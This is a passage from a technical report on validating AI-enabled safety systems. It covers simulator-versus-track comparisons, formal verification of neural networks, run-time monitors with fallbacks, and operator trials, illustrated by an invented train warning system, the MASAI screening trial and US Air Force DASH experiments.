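The results agree in 188 of the 200 encounters (94%), but the simulator reproduced only 8 of the 16 real misses. A simulator that never produced a miss would have agreed in 184 encounters (92%).

Comparing overall failure rates, as Zhao and colleagues proposed, would hide this kind of problem. The experiments with the small car show how misleading these rates can be. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the same courses in four ways: in a simulator, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, in mixed reality, and entirely in the real world. In mixed reality, the real car drove while software inserted virtual objects into its real sensor data. The table gives the number of failed runs.

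| Driving system and course | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
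| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator reproduced none of the real failures, although the overall failure rates looked roughly similar, at 17% in simulation and 24% in reality across all six rows. All the simulated failures were on a course that the same system always completed in reality. Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in every row.

One of the discrepancies arose because the simulator made obstacles too easy to detect. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all 8 runs of the hard course both in reality and in the simulator, so its real failures had come from detecting obstacles. The simulated car also turned too sharply. For the same commands, its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns and 14% too small on right turns, so validation on right turns alone would have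 missed most of the error.

These were a few runs of a toy-sized car indoors, and success with mixed reality there may not carry over to trains. Simulation did better in earlier trials with a full-size car on a test track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports 8 physical runs of two scenarios that had failed in simulation. The car was unsafe in 5 of them, including one in which it collided. In scenarios that had been safe or marginally safe in simulation, 93.3% of the physical runs were safe.

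However, the physical results varied widely. In one scenario, the smallest distance between the car and the obstacle ranged from 3 to 14 metres across runs. A single physical run can therefore disagree with a simulation by chance, so the railway should repeat at least some of its pairs several times.

Few researchers compare test verdicts. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 survey, 107 measured how well sensor data or perception results corresponded, and only 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. More realistic images may not change a system's behaviour, but a small timing error near a braking threshold can turn a pass into a failure.

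### Correcting simulated results

Paired results can also correct an estimate from simulation. Suppose the invented railway simulates another 10,000 encounters, drawn in the same way as the 200 pairs, and finds a miss rate of 5%. Among the pairs, the rate was 8% on the track and 6% in simulation. Adding the difference of 2 percentage points to the 5% gives a corrected estimate of 7%. The survey describes Sim2Val, a more refined method of this type.

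The corrected estimate is only slightly more precise, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the 200 physical encounters alone. The 10,000 simulated encounters improve precision about as much as 43 more physical ones would, and an unlimited number of simulated encounters would be equivalent to only about 47. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs, so only more pairs or a better simulator would reduce it much.

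When failures are rare, randomly drawn pairs will probably contain no real misses, which is also the problem with comparing failure rates. The railway can learn more from each pair by comparing how early the alarms came, not only whether they came in time. For example, real alarms might come 0.9 seconds later than simulated ones on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds. An alarm must come at least 8 seconds before the train would reach the person. To allow for the average delay plus three standard deviations, the railway would pass a simulated encounter only if the alarm came at least 10.7 seconds before the train would arrive.

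This stricter rule reduces false confidence but increases false alarms, and the railway should report both. The rule also assumes that every real failure is a late alarm. If the real camera cannot distinguish a dark coat from a wet embankment but the simulated camera can, adding more margin will not reveal the miss.

### When simulated results count

A simulated failure is worth investigating even if the simulator is poor, since the physical test that follows will show whether the failure is real. A simulated pass can count towards a claim only if there is evidence that the real system would also pass. At a minimum, the railway would need to have accredited the simulator for that claim and those conditions before the runs, using physical tests that were not used to build it. The railway must also use the same version of the warning system and add the uncertainty about the gap between simulation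 and reality to the uncertainty of the result. If the claim is about a rate, the simulated encounters must also follow the operational profile.

Even then, simulation cannot easily replace the physical trial for the invented limit of 1 miss in 1,000. A real miss can occur in an encounter that the simulator passes. To show by counting alone that this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, the railway would need about 3,000 random pairs with no such disagreement, and therefore as many physical encounters as the original trial required. Simulation reduces physical testing only when evidence besides counting supports it, such as a consistent margin or well-understood physics.

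Agreement between several simulators is a weak substitute, because they may share the same modelling errors. Changes to the system or the simulator can make earlier comparisons obsolete. If the supplier retrains the detector, the detector may start to rely on an image detail that the simulator renders badly. The railway would have to repeat at least the pairs that the change could affect.

In other cases, simulated results should only guide physical testing, for example by identifying narrow passes. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), researchers took the tests a driverless car had passed in simulation and repeated on a real track only those in which a warning sign, such as the model's uncertainty, was above its median. This method saves physical tests but misses any real failure in a test that the car passed comfortably in simulation. The railway could physically repeat all its narrow passes and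 a random sample of the others.

The hardest cases to test are the ones nobody can stage, such as a child running in front of a train. When live data are scarce, Manual 5000.102 allows programmes to validate parts of a model separately, along with the connections between them. The railway could check the simulated camera by photographing a moving child-sized dummy from a stationary train, and check the simulated train against ordinary braking runs. Known physical laws can then support some extrapolation, provided the railway quantifies the uncertainty. These laws can predict how quickly the child's image grows as the train approaches, but not whether a trained detector will recognise a running child through a vibrating windscreen. DoD acknowledges that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation in part of the operating range. In that case, engineers can still use the simulated child to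 find faults, but the acceptance authority should treat the detector's performance with real children as unproven.

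## Mathematical proof and limits enforced in operation

Tests on a track, on stored images or in a simulator show how the invented warning system behaves in the cases the railway tries. A mathematical proof, or formal verification, can cover every input in a stated range. Where no proof is possible, engineers can add a simpler component that takes over when the learned part leaves safe limits.

### What a solver proves

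A verification problem for a neural network consists of the network, a property and a time limit. The property defines a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in it. A program called a solver proves that the condition holds throughout the region, finds a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the condition), or runs out of time.

An invented network, small enough to check by hand, takes as inputs the brightness of a person's coat, p, and the brightness of the background, b. Both range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network calculates a contrast score, s, and the alarm sounds if s is at least 0.2.

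h₁ = max(0, p − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − p)

s = h₁ + h₂

The units h₁ and h₂ are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Many neural networks use them.

Interval bounds are the simplest method of proof. The solver works out the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity, one step at a time. For a light coat against a dark background, p − b is at least 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and at most 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Since b − p is always negative, h₂ is 0. The score therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the alarm sounds for each of the infinitely many combinations in the region.

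| Property | p | b | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a light coat | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Alarm for a coat of almost any shade | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Score never above 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

For a coat of almost any shade, the bounds do not rule out a score below 0.2. This does not disprove the property, because the bounds may be too wide. But a search finds a counterexample at p = b = 0.2, where a dark coat is against an equally dark background.

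The bounds are too wide to prove that the score never exceeds 1. They allow h₁ and h₂ to both equal 1, which would require the coat to be both lighter and darker than the background. The solver can prove the property by splitting the problem into two cases. If p is at least b, then h₂ is 0 and s is at most 1. If p is less than b, then h₁ is 0 and s is again at most 1.

Every unit that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases. With 300 such units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this exponential growth as a limit on the size of the networks that solvers can handle.

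### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, used 45 networks with 300 units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. Because there are so few inputs, engineers can write a requirement as ranges of numbers. For example, they can require the network to advise a turn whenever another aircraft is close and directly ahead.

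*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, introduced a solver that could verify safety properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. The solver does the ordinary arithmetic first and postpones splitting units into cases. It can often ignore many of the units, as *DeepSafe* (2017) explains. Even so, it took days on some of the original problems and never finished others.

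The ACAS Xu problems are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 competing tools settled all 186 of them within the limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results for six sets of problems.

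| Task of the network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classification, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
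| Image classification, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of the largest network, although some allowed only a single pixel to change. It left 77 problems unresolved for transformers, which use more complicated arithmetic, even though their designers had made them shallower and narrower than usual. The traffic sign networks were between 82% and 96% accurate on ordinary German images, yet the solver found small pixel changes that made them misclassify signs in 36 of 45 problems, and it proved none of the networks robust.

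The 94% figure would not apply to a network chosen by the railway. Some designers removed problems that a basic method could solve, which made their sets harder, while others simplified the networks first.

Solvers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformer problems, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200. Nobody refuted them, but the designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples and warned that the set might not reveal faulty tools. An acceptance authority should therefore ask for a second tool's result or for a proof that a separate program can check. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

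Robustness tests that attack a network can find counterexamples, but a failed attack does not prove that none exist. One set of competition problems contained counterexamples designed to escape a standard attack. A simple tool that relied on that attack found none of them, while the competition's winner found 45.

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and near a threshold that rounding can turn a pass into a failure. A proof about the invented supplier's full-size detector would not automatically apply to the compressed version in the cab.

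### How a proof could serve certification

The European aviation regulator, EASA, has examined how such proofs could help with approval. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, it worked with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace on using formal methods in learning assurance, the documented development process mentioned earlier. According to EASA's release announcement, the resulting April 2023 report dealt with objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model.

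The industrial example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Collins also supplied three networks for this task to the verification competition, with these kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** if 2 to 16 of the inputs change by a stated amount, between 5% and 40%, the estimate must stay within set limits.
- **Monotonicity:** if readings shift in one direction by 5% to 20%, the estimate must move in the expected direction.
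- **If-then:** if the inputs lie in stated ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

Suppose a certification objective requires the estimate to remain stable despite sensor errors. The applicant could take the size of those errors from the sensor's specification and write the objective as a robustness property. A proof would be evidence that the network meets the objective for all errors up to that size. A counterexample would give engineers an exact input to investigate, and a timeout would show where they still need tests or a different argument.

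Seven tools settled all 62 of the Collins problems, so the method is practical for networks of this size. However, the robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around points picked at random from a test dataset. Fifty such proofs cover only fifty small neighbourhoods and do not guarantee anything about readings between them.

EASA has since completed a broader research project that covered guarantees of robustness, and it plans to use the findings in its AI rules. EASA says one of the project's examples was ACAS Xu for drones.

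### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof covers only the property that someone has written down. Engineers can specify how an estimate of remaining life should respond to a sensor reading because the reading has a known physical meaning. The hypothetical person detector takes a grid of pixels as input, and no agreed formula defines which grids show a person in fog. The lack of such a formula makes test results hard to judge and also prevents a proof that the detector identifies people correctly.

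A planner can write a substitute. For the small contrast network, suppose that fog of density f mixes every brightness with a pale grey of 0.9. A coat of brightness p then appears as (1 − f)p + 0.9f, and a background of brightness b changes in the same way. The grey cancels out when the network subtracts one from the other, leaving a contrast of (1 − f) × |p − b|. The light coat's contrast was at least 0.3 without fog, so the alarm is certain to sound if (1 − f) × 0.3 ≥ 0.2, which holds for any fog density up to one third.

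The proof is valid, but the background is further away than the person, so in real fog there is more fog in front of it. If p = 0.6 and b = 0.3, with a density of 0.1 in front of the person and 0.3 in front of the background, the coat appears at 0.63 and the background at 0.48. The contrast is 0.15 and the alarm does not sound, although both densities are below one third.

The vision problems in the competition rely on similar substitutes. In one set, an indoor object recogniser must give the same answer when the camera moves by distances such as 0.01 millimetres. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties in this set, but a camera on a moving train shakes far more than that. Another set uses an object detector, which is closer to the railway's task. In 66 of 72 problems, the winner proved that the detector would still find the same object after any small change to the pixels. However, those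 images were 52 pixels square, and fog would change the pixels by more than the proofs cover.

Researchers also use a second network to generate images, such as a view of a vehicle at a given distance, and verify the two networks together. This allows more realistic changes, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce. The Department of Defense cautions that formal verification may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

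### Handing over to a simpler system

Run-time assurance offers some protection even when nobody can prove how the learned part behaves. A monitor checks the system in use and triggers a safe fallback when the system crosses a stated limit. The fallback can be an alert, a recovery manoeuvre or a shutdown. The Department of Defense describes a deterministic "wrapper" with the authority to intervene and guide the system to a fail-safe condition. The monitor does not depend on how the learned part works, so it can stay in place when the supplier retrains the model. Limits on the actions of AI agents follow the same principle.

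In the invented example, the monitor could measure visibility once a second from the contrast of trackside markers at known positions. Suppose the operating conditions require at least 400 metres. If visibility falls below that, the unit alerts the driver that it can no longer be relied on, and the driver slows enough that the train can stop within the distance they can see.

The railway then has to claim that the monitor recognises thick fog, that the switching logic always acts on it, and that the train is safe with the driver in sole charge, rather than that the detector works in thick fog.

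The switching logic can be simple enough to prove correct. Suppose it has three modes (normal, handing over and fallback) and remembers whether the last reading was low and whether the camera signal was present. It has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. Each state has four possible next inputs, which gives 48 transitions, and a program can check them all. This check could prove, for example, that two low readings in a row always cause a handover. The proof would not cover whether the readings are correct, so the railway still has to test how well the monitor measures visibility.

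The safety claim can rest on a monitor only for dangers that the monitor can detect. A visibility monitor does nothing if the detector misses someone on a clear day. The protection against missed signals described earlier relied on a stored list of signal locations, and no such list exists for people on the track. Showing that the detector meets the invented limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters within the operating conditions therefore still depends on testing it.

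The department's guidebook suggests that monitors may use machine learning to detect anomalies. Such a monitor might detect more kinds of problems, but the railway would need the same kind of evidence for it as for the detector.

### Testing the monitor and the fallback

Run-time assurance must itself be verified and validated, and the Department of Defense calls defining the safety limits a significant challenge. The fictional railway would need at least the tests below. Their pass criteria are also made up.

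| What to test | How | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Missed triggers | Cross the visibility limit slowly and suddenly, by day and night | None in 299 crossings |
| False triggers | Drive in good visibility, with low sun, tunnels and dirty markers | At most 1 in 200 hours |
| Time to switch | Time the interval from crossing the limit to warning the driver | At most 3 seconds |
| Fallback | Trigger it at top speed, on curves and on wet rails | The train can always stop within the visible distance |
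| Return to normal | Let visibility hover around 400 metres | No repeated switching |
| Failure of the monitor | Cut its power or freeze its image | Warning light within 5 seconds |

If the monitor misses none of 299 crossings, the formula for the acceptance trial gives 95% confidence, under the same conditions, that it misses at most 1 in 100.

Reducing false triggers usually makes the monitor slower. Suppose 1 reading in 1,000 is wrongly low in clear weather. A monitor that reacts to a single reading would produce 3.6 false triggers an hour. Requiring two low readings in a row would reduce this to about one every 280 hours if the errors were independent, and would delay the handover by only a second. But low sun on the lens can spoil many readings in a row, so the railway has to measure the false-trigger rate on real journeys.

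The delay also has a limit. At 25 metres per second, the train reaches a person 400 metres ahead in 16 seconds. The driver needs 8 seconds' warning, which leaves 8 seconds for the monitor and the switching logic. If the railway dealt with false triggers by averaging visibility over 10 seconds, the handover could come too late.

A flight-test case in the guidebook shows why the handover needs as much attention as the trigger. Before flying an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a team carried out a system-theoretic process analysis, the method described earlier for finding unsafe commands. Although the aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team found that the protection meant to keep it within its flight limits was inadequate. Some procedures for handing over between the software and the human were ambiguous, and the transition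 manoeuvre might have been unsafe. The analysis uncovered 50 additional safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes to the test procedures. Experts identified these possible failures by reasoning, so the count does not show how many would have occurred in flight.

The fallback can also contribute more to the remaining risk than the monitor. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 encounters on the invented railway happen below the visibility limit, and the detector would miss 3 of those 10 people. The monitor fails to trigger in 2% of these encounters, and after a handover the driver fails to stop in time in 5%. Missed triggers then leave 0.06 people per 1,000 encounters without protection (10 × 0.02 × 0.3), while the fallback fails for 0.49 (10 × 0.98 × 0.05). A perfect monitor would reduce the total only from 0.55 to 0.50.

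This calculation assumes that the monitor and the detector fail independently. If both use the same camera, a dirty lens could make both fail at once, and missed triggers could leave up to 0.2 people per 1,000 encounters without protection. The railway should test the two together under faults that affect both, such as dirt, condensation and a loose camera mount. The 5% failure rate for drivers is the most important figure, and the railway can measure it only in trials with drivers.

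## Trials with operators in realistic conditions

In the invented train example, an alarm helps only if the driver hears it, believes it and brakes. Suppose the unit meets its limit and warns in time of 9,990 out of 10,000 people on the track, and drivers brake in time after 95% of those alarms. Drivers then fail to brake in time for about 500 people the unit detected and at most 10 it missed. A perfect detector would prevent at most 10 of these failures. Braking in time after 96% of alarms instead of 95% would prevent about 100.

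### Over-reliance, under-reliance and workload

Under-reliance means ignoring or doubting a system when it is right, and false alarms encourage it. The railway's invented limit was 1 false alarm in 50 hours of driving. If 1,000 drivers each drive for 1,000 hours a year, that limit allows 20,000 false alarms a year, against about 200 real encounters. About 99% of alarms would be false, and the average driver would have a real encounter once in five years. A driver might sensibly learn to look for a person before braking, but would then lose some of the 8 seconds.

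Over-reliance means acting on a system's output when it is wrong, or failing to act because the system stayed silent. It can make a useful system harmful. Suppose that in heavy snow, outside the unit's operating conditions, unaided drivers fail to see 200 of 1,000 people in time, and the unit misses 300. If drivers with the unit watch as carefully as before, respond to every alarm, and miss people independently of the unit, only 60 of the 300 go unnoticed. If they have come to wait for the alarm and overlook 80% of the people the unit misses, 240 go unnoticed, compared with 200 when drivers have no unit.

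Workload is the effort a task demands of a person, compared with what that person can give. Drivers overlook things when their workload is too high, and their attention drifts when it is too low. A claim that AI reduces workload needs checking, because the word is also used in this field for things other than strain on the operator. In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense uses it for how much work the system can handle, and studies of medical screening often use it for the number of images doctors read.

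### What to record

A trial with operators should record more than whether the task succeeded, because the average result can be good even when some drivers could not manage without the alarm.

| What to record | How the invented railway could measure it |
|---|---|
| Task outcome | Share of encounters in which the driver brakes in time |
| Time | Seconds from the alarm, or from the person coming into view, to braking |
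| Errors caught and missed | Whether the driver brakes when the unit wrongly stays silent, and how the driver handles a false alarm |
| Behaviour outside the expected conditions | The same measures in snow or fog beyond the stated limits |
| Ability to predict the system | Pause the simulator and ask whether the unit will detect the person ahead |
| Recovery | Time from a failure of the unit until the driver is again driving safely by sight |
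| Workload | Drivers' own ratings, heart rate, or speed at a small second task |

The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Testers must also count how often the system performs unintended tasks and evaluate the instructions that users receive. The manual also provides for cognitive and physiological measurements of operator strain.

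It also lists confidence between the user and the system, though more confidence is not always better. If drivers in the invented trial expect an alarm in 95% of foggy encounters but the unit sounds in only 60%, they trust it too much, and the railway should train them or restrict the operating conditions.

### A trial with train drivers

The railway could ask each driver to complete two sessions in a cab simulator, one with the warning unit and one without. Half the drivers, chosen at random, start with the unit. The two sessions use different but equally difficult routes, which the testers also assign at random.

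The order matters because drivers improve with practice. Suppose the unit raises the share of encounters in which drivers brake in time by 6 percentage points, and a second session raises it by 4. If everyone drives without the unit first, its measured benefit is 10 points. If the order is random, drivers who get the unit second do 10 points better with it, and those who get it first do only 2 points better with it. The average is the correct 6. This works if practice helps both groups equally. Drivers who have just used the unit may watch less carefully once it is gone, which would make the unit look more effective than it is, so the railway should also compare the two groups on their first sessions alone.

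At 1 miss in 1,000, hardly any driver would experience a miss during the trial. The testers therefore seed errors, or insert them on purpose. Late in the session with the unit, after several correct alarms, they suppress one alarm. The other session includes an equally difficult encounter for comparison. Drivers know that the unit can fail but not when. Suppressing more alarms would produce more data but would also teach drivers not to trust the unit. The seeded misses should involve people like those the detector missed in earlier tests, such as someone in a dark coat against a dark embankment, because drivers may find them hard to see too.

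Before the first session, the railway fixes two pass criteria:

- Within the operating conditions, drivers brake in time more often with the unit than without it.
- When the unit wrongly stays silent, the share of drivers who brake in time is at most 10 percentage points lower than without the unit.

The second, a non-inferiority criterion, sets a margin for how much worse the result may be, and the trial has to rule out any greater loss. Suppose one driver in five brakes in time in only one of the two comparable encounters. If the unit really makes no difference, the railway needs about 124 drivers for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point loss with 95% confidence. With 40 drivers, the trial could not rule out a loss of nearly 12 points, even if equal numbers braked in time in both sessions.

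The drivers should come from the depots that will use the unit, and some should be recently qualified. The supplier's test drivers know the unit's weaknesses too well to stand in for depot drivers.

### Breast screening in Sweden

A large Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested AI-supported screening on real patients using a non-inferiority criterion. Earlier work had tested AI on stored images. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), researchers ran an AI system on previous mammograms from 429 women with interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round. Such a study can show whether the software marks the right place, but not whether a radiologist would have acted on the mark.

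Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the software helped them find suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, with a non-inferiority margin of 20%.

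The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI-supported method met the criterion because the upper limit was below 1.20. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, and the data are compatible with an increase of up to 18%.

Other outcomes favoured AI more clearly. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women was less conclusive. It found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical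 reasoning.

A higher detection rate is hard to interpret alone, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the patient. The same problem affects sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detected, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Dividing the detection rate by the sum of the detection and interval rates gives nearly the same figures: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) is 80.5%, and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) is 74.0%. If the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, so they account for about two thirds of the gain. The position paper treats the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

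The trial compared the two complete ways of working that a health service has to choose between. Because of this design, its main result cannot separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of the new division of labour, or show how often radiologists accepted a wrong score.

### Battle management in the US Air Force

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces during combat.

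The first experiment, in April, came closest to the design described above. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that battle managers worked through a simulated scenario without the tools and then similar scenarios with them. With the tools, average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been, and the software made errors at about the same rate as the humans. But the session without tools always came first, so the improvement includes any effect of practice. Operators also helped developers refine the tools during the event, so it is hard to tell which version produced the result.

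In the second experiment, the tools matched weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two suppliers' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were as accurate as humans. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general involved in the project said that not all the AI plans were viable and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

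Even the size of the speed-up depends on how it is counted. Human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, and the tools took about 8 seconds to produce ten. That is 120 times faster per set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes the project's director as saying the tools were 16 times faster.

More output can also mean more checking. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, as the Department of War reports for one tool, 90 of every 300 would be wrong, and checking all 300 at 10 seconds each would take an operator 50 minutes. The tools ranked their recommendations, so an operator might look at only the first few, whose validity would then matter far more than the overall percentage. The department adds that one adjustment would have raised the tool's validity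 to over 90%, but a correction identified after seeing the results needs a new test.

Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in the third experiment the best tool generated plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. Humans took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were valid. These figures compare software with people, and don't measure how people perform when they use the software. They also come from the best of several tools, which favours the machines.

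The director gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and given them unfamiliar data. The winning company had reformatted the briefing material so that its software could use it. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

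One participant told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that they increased her trust. That trust was justified only if she could spot what was missing or wrong under pressure, which a trial with deliberately planted errors could have measured.

| | MASAI | DASH experiments, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Random assignment to AI-supported or standard reading | First experiment: work without tools, always first. Third: human plans against software plans |
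| Main outcome | Cancers that emerged after screening | Speed, number of options and share judged valid |
| Size | 105,934 women | Five software teams, then seven in each later event; official accounts give no number of operators |
| Criterion set beforehand | 20% margin | None in the official accounts |
| Independence | Public and charitable funding; results in a medical journal | The Air Force ran the experiments and published the results through its own press staff |

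MASAI provides much stronger evidence for acceptance, mainly because it had a control group and measured an outcome that matters to patients. Its independence is limited because its last-named author also led the 2021 study, which had at least one author affiliated with ScreenPoint Medical, a supplier of screening software. The official DASH accounts omit who judged the plans and whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

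The comparison is slightly unfair, since the Air Force was exploring what tools to build, and a two-week sprint is a reasonable way to do that. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, reports early signs of faster decisions in a May 2026 follow-up, though analysis was still under way in July. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later event at which researchers collected data on workload, which could help establish whether operators can keep up with the software's output.

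### Trials during limited use

Developers object that good trials take too long. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, partly because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. The trial tested version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The share of interval cancers given the highest score did not improve (44.5% and 45.0%). In MASAI, two radiologists read each examination with the highest score, so a new version could change who gets a second reading, and the trial's result does not automatically apply to it.

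The usual reply is to run the trial while the system is in limited use. MASAI, for example, took place inside a public screening programme. Random assignment is still useful in such settings. The European position paper cites non-randomised studies in which detection was 17% and 18% higher with AI, but differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of such gains.

The invented railway could fit the unit to 20 trains. At first the unit records its alarms without sounding them. The railway then picks half the drivers at random to hear the alarm, while all drivers remain fully responsible for watching the track. It randomizes by driver rather than by day because drivers who got into the habit of waiting for the alarm on Monday would still wait for it on Tuesday, when it was switched off.

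If each train runs for 10 hours a day, the drivers with the alarm drive a combined 100 hours a day. At the permitted rate, they hear about 60 false alarms in a month, enough to show whether they have started to hesitate when the alarm sounds. After several months, they could return to the simulator for the sessions with seeded misses. By then they would have habits that drivers new to the alarm would not.

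The 20 trains would meet only about 15 people on the track in a year, so this trial could not show whether the alarm prevents collisions. Limited use can also turn into full use without anyone deciding it should. The acceptance authority should set an end date and criteria for each stage, and the supplier should not change the system version until the stage ends. Monitoring after full release is a separate task.

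### Rare failures

A trial with seeded errors measures how drivers respond to an error, but not how often the error occurs. To measure that, the railway needs a separate, much larger test of the unit. It can then multiply the two rates. If the unit misses 1 person in 1,000 and drivers fail to brake in time for 40% of the people it misses, the combined failure rate is 0.4 per 1,000 encounters. This calculation is valid only if the seeded misses are as hard for drivers to notice as the real ones.

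The number of drivers also limits what the trial can rule out. If all 124 braked in time after a seeded miss, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.4% at 95% confidence. Even MASAI had only about 53,000 women in its AI group. If the software caused radiologists to overlook an unusual cancer in 1 woman in 50,000, that group would have included about one such case on average, and nobody could have told it apart from an ordinary miss.

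Simulator sessions probably also overstate how alert drivers are. A driver who sees several people on the track in two hours expects another, whereas a driver in service may go five years without seeing one. Longer and duller sessions would reduce the difference, but no affordable trial can reproduce five years without such an event.

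## Evidence from systems in service

Only ordinary service can show how train drivers respond to an alarm after five years without encountering anyone on the track. It also shows the true operational profile, including conditions nobody thought to list, and in time it provides more encounters than any trial. A railway might therefore hope to test less before release and learn the rest from trains in service.

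When evidence comes from systems in service, people may be hurt before anyone learns anything. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes two crashes that were enough to close driverless car programmes. In 2018 an Uber development vehicle killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

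Records from service also leave out failures. The log of the invented train warning system would list every alarm, but not the people the detector missed. If the driver saw them and braked in time, perhaps nobody would report a miss. The railway would have to review footage or fit a second sensor to count the misses. Interventions are also hard to assess because, as Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the model they use.

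### A sepsis model in American hospitals

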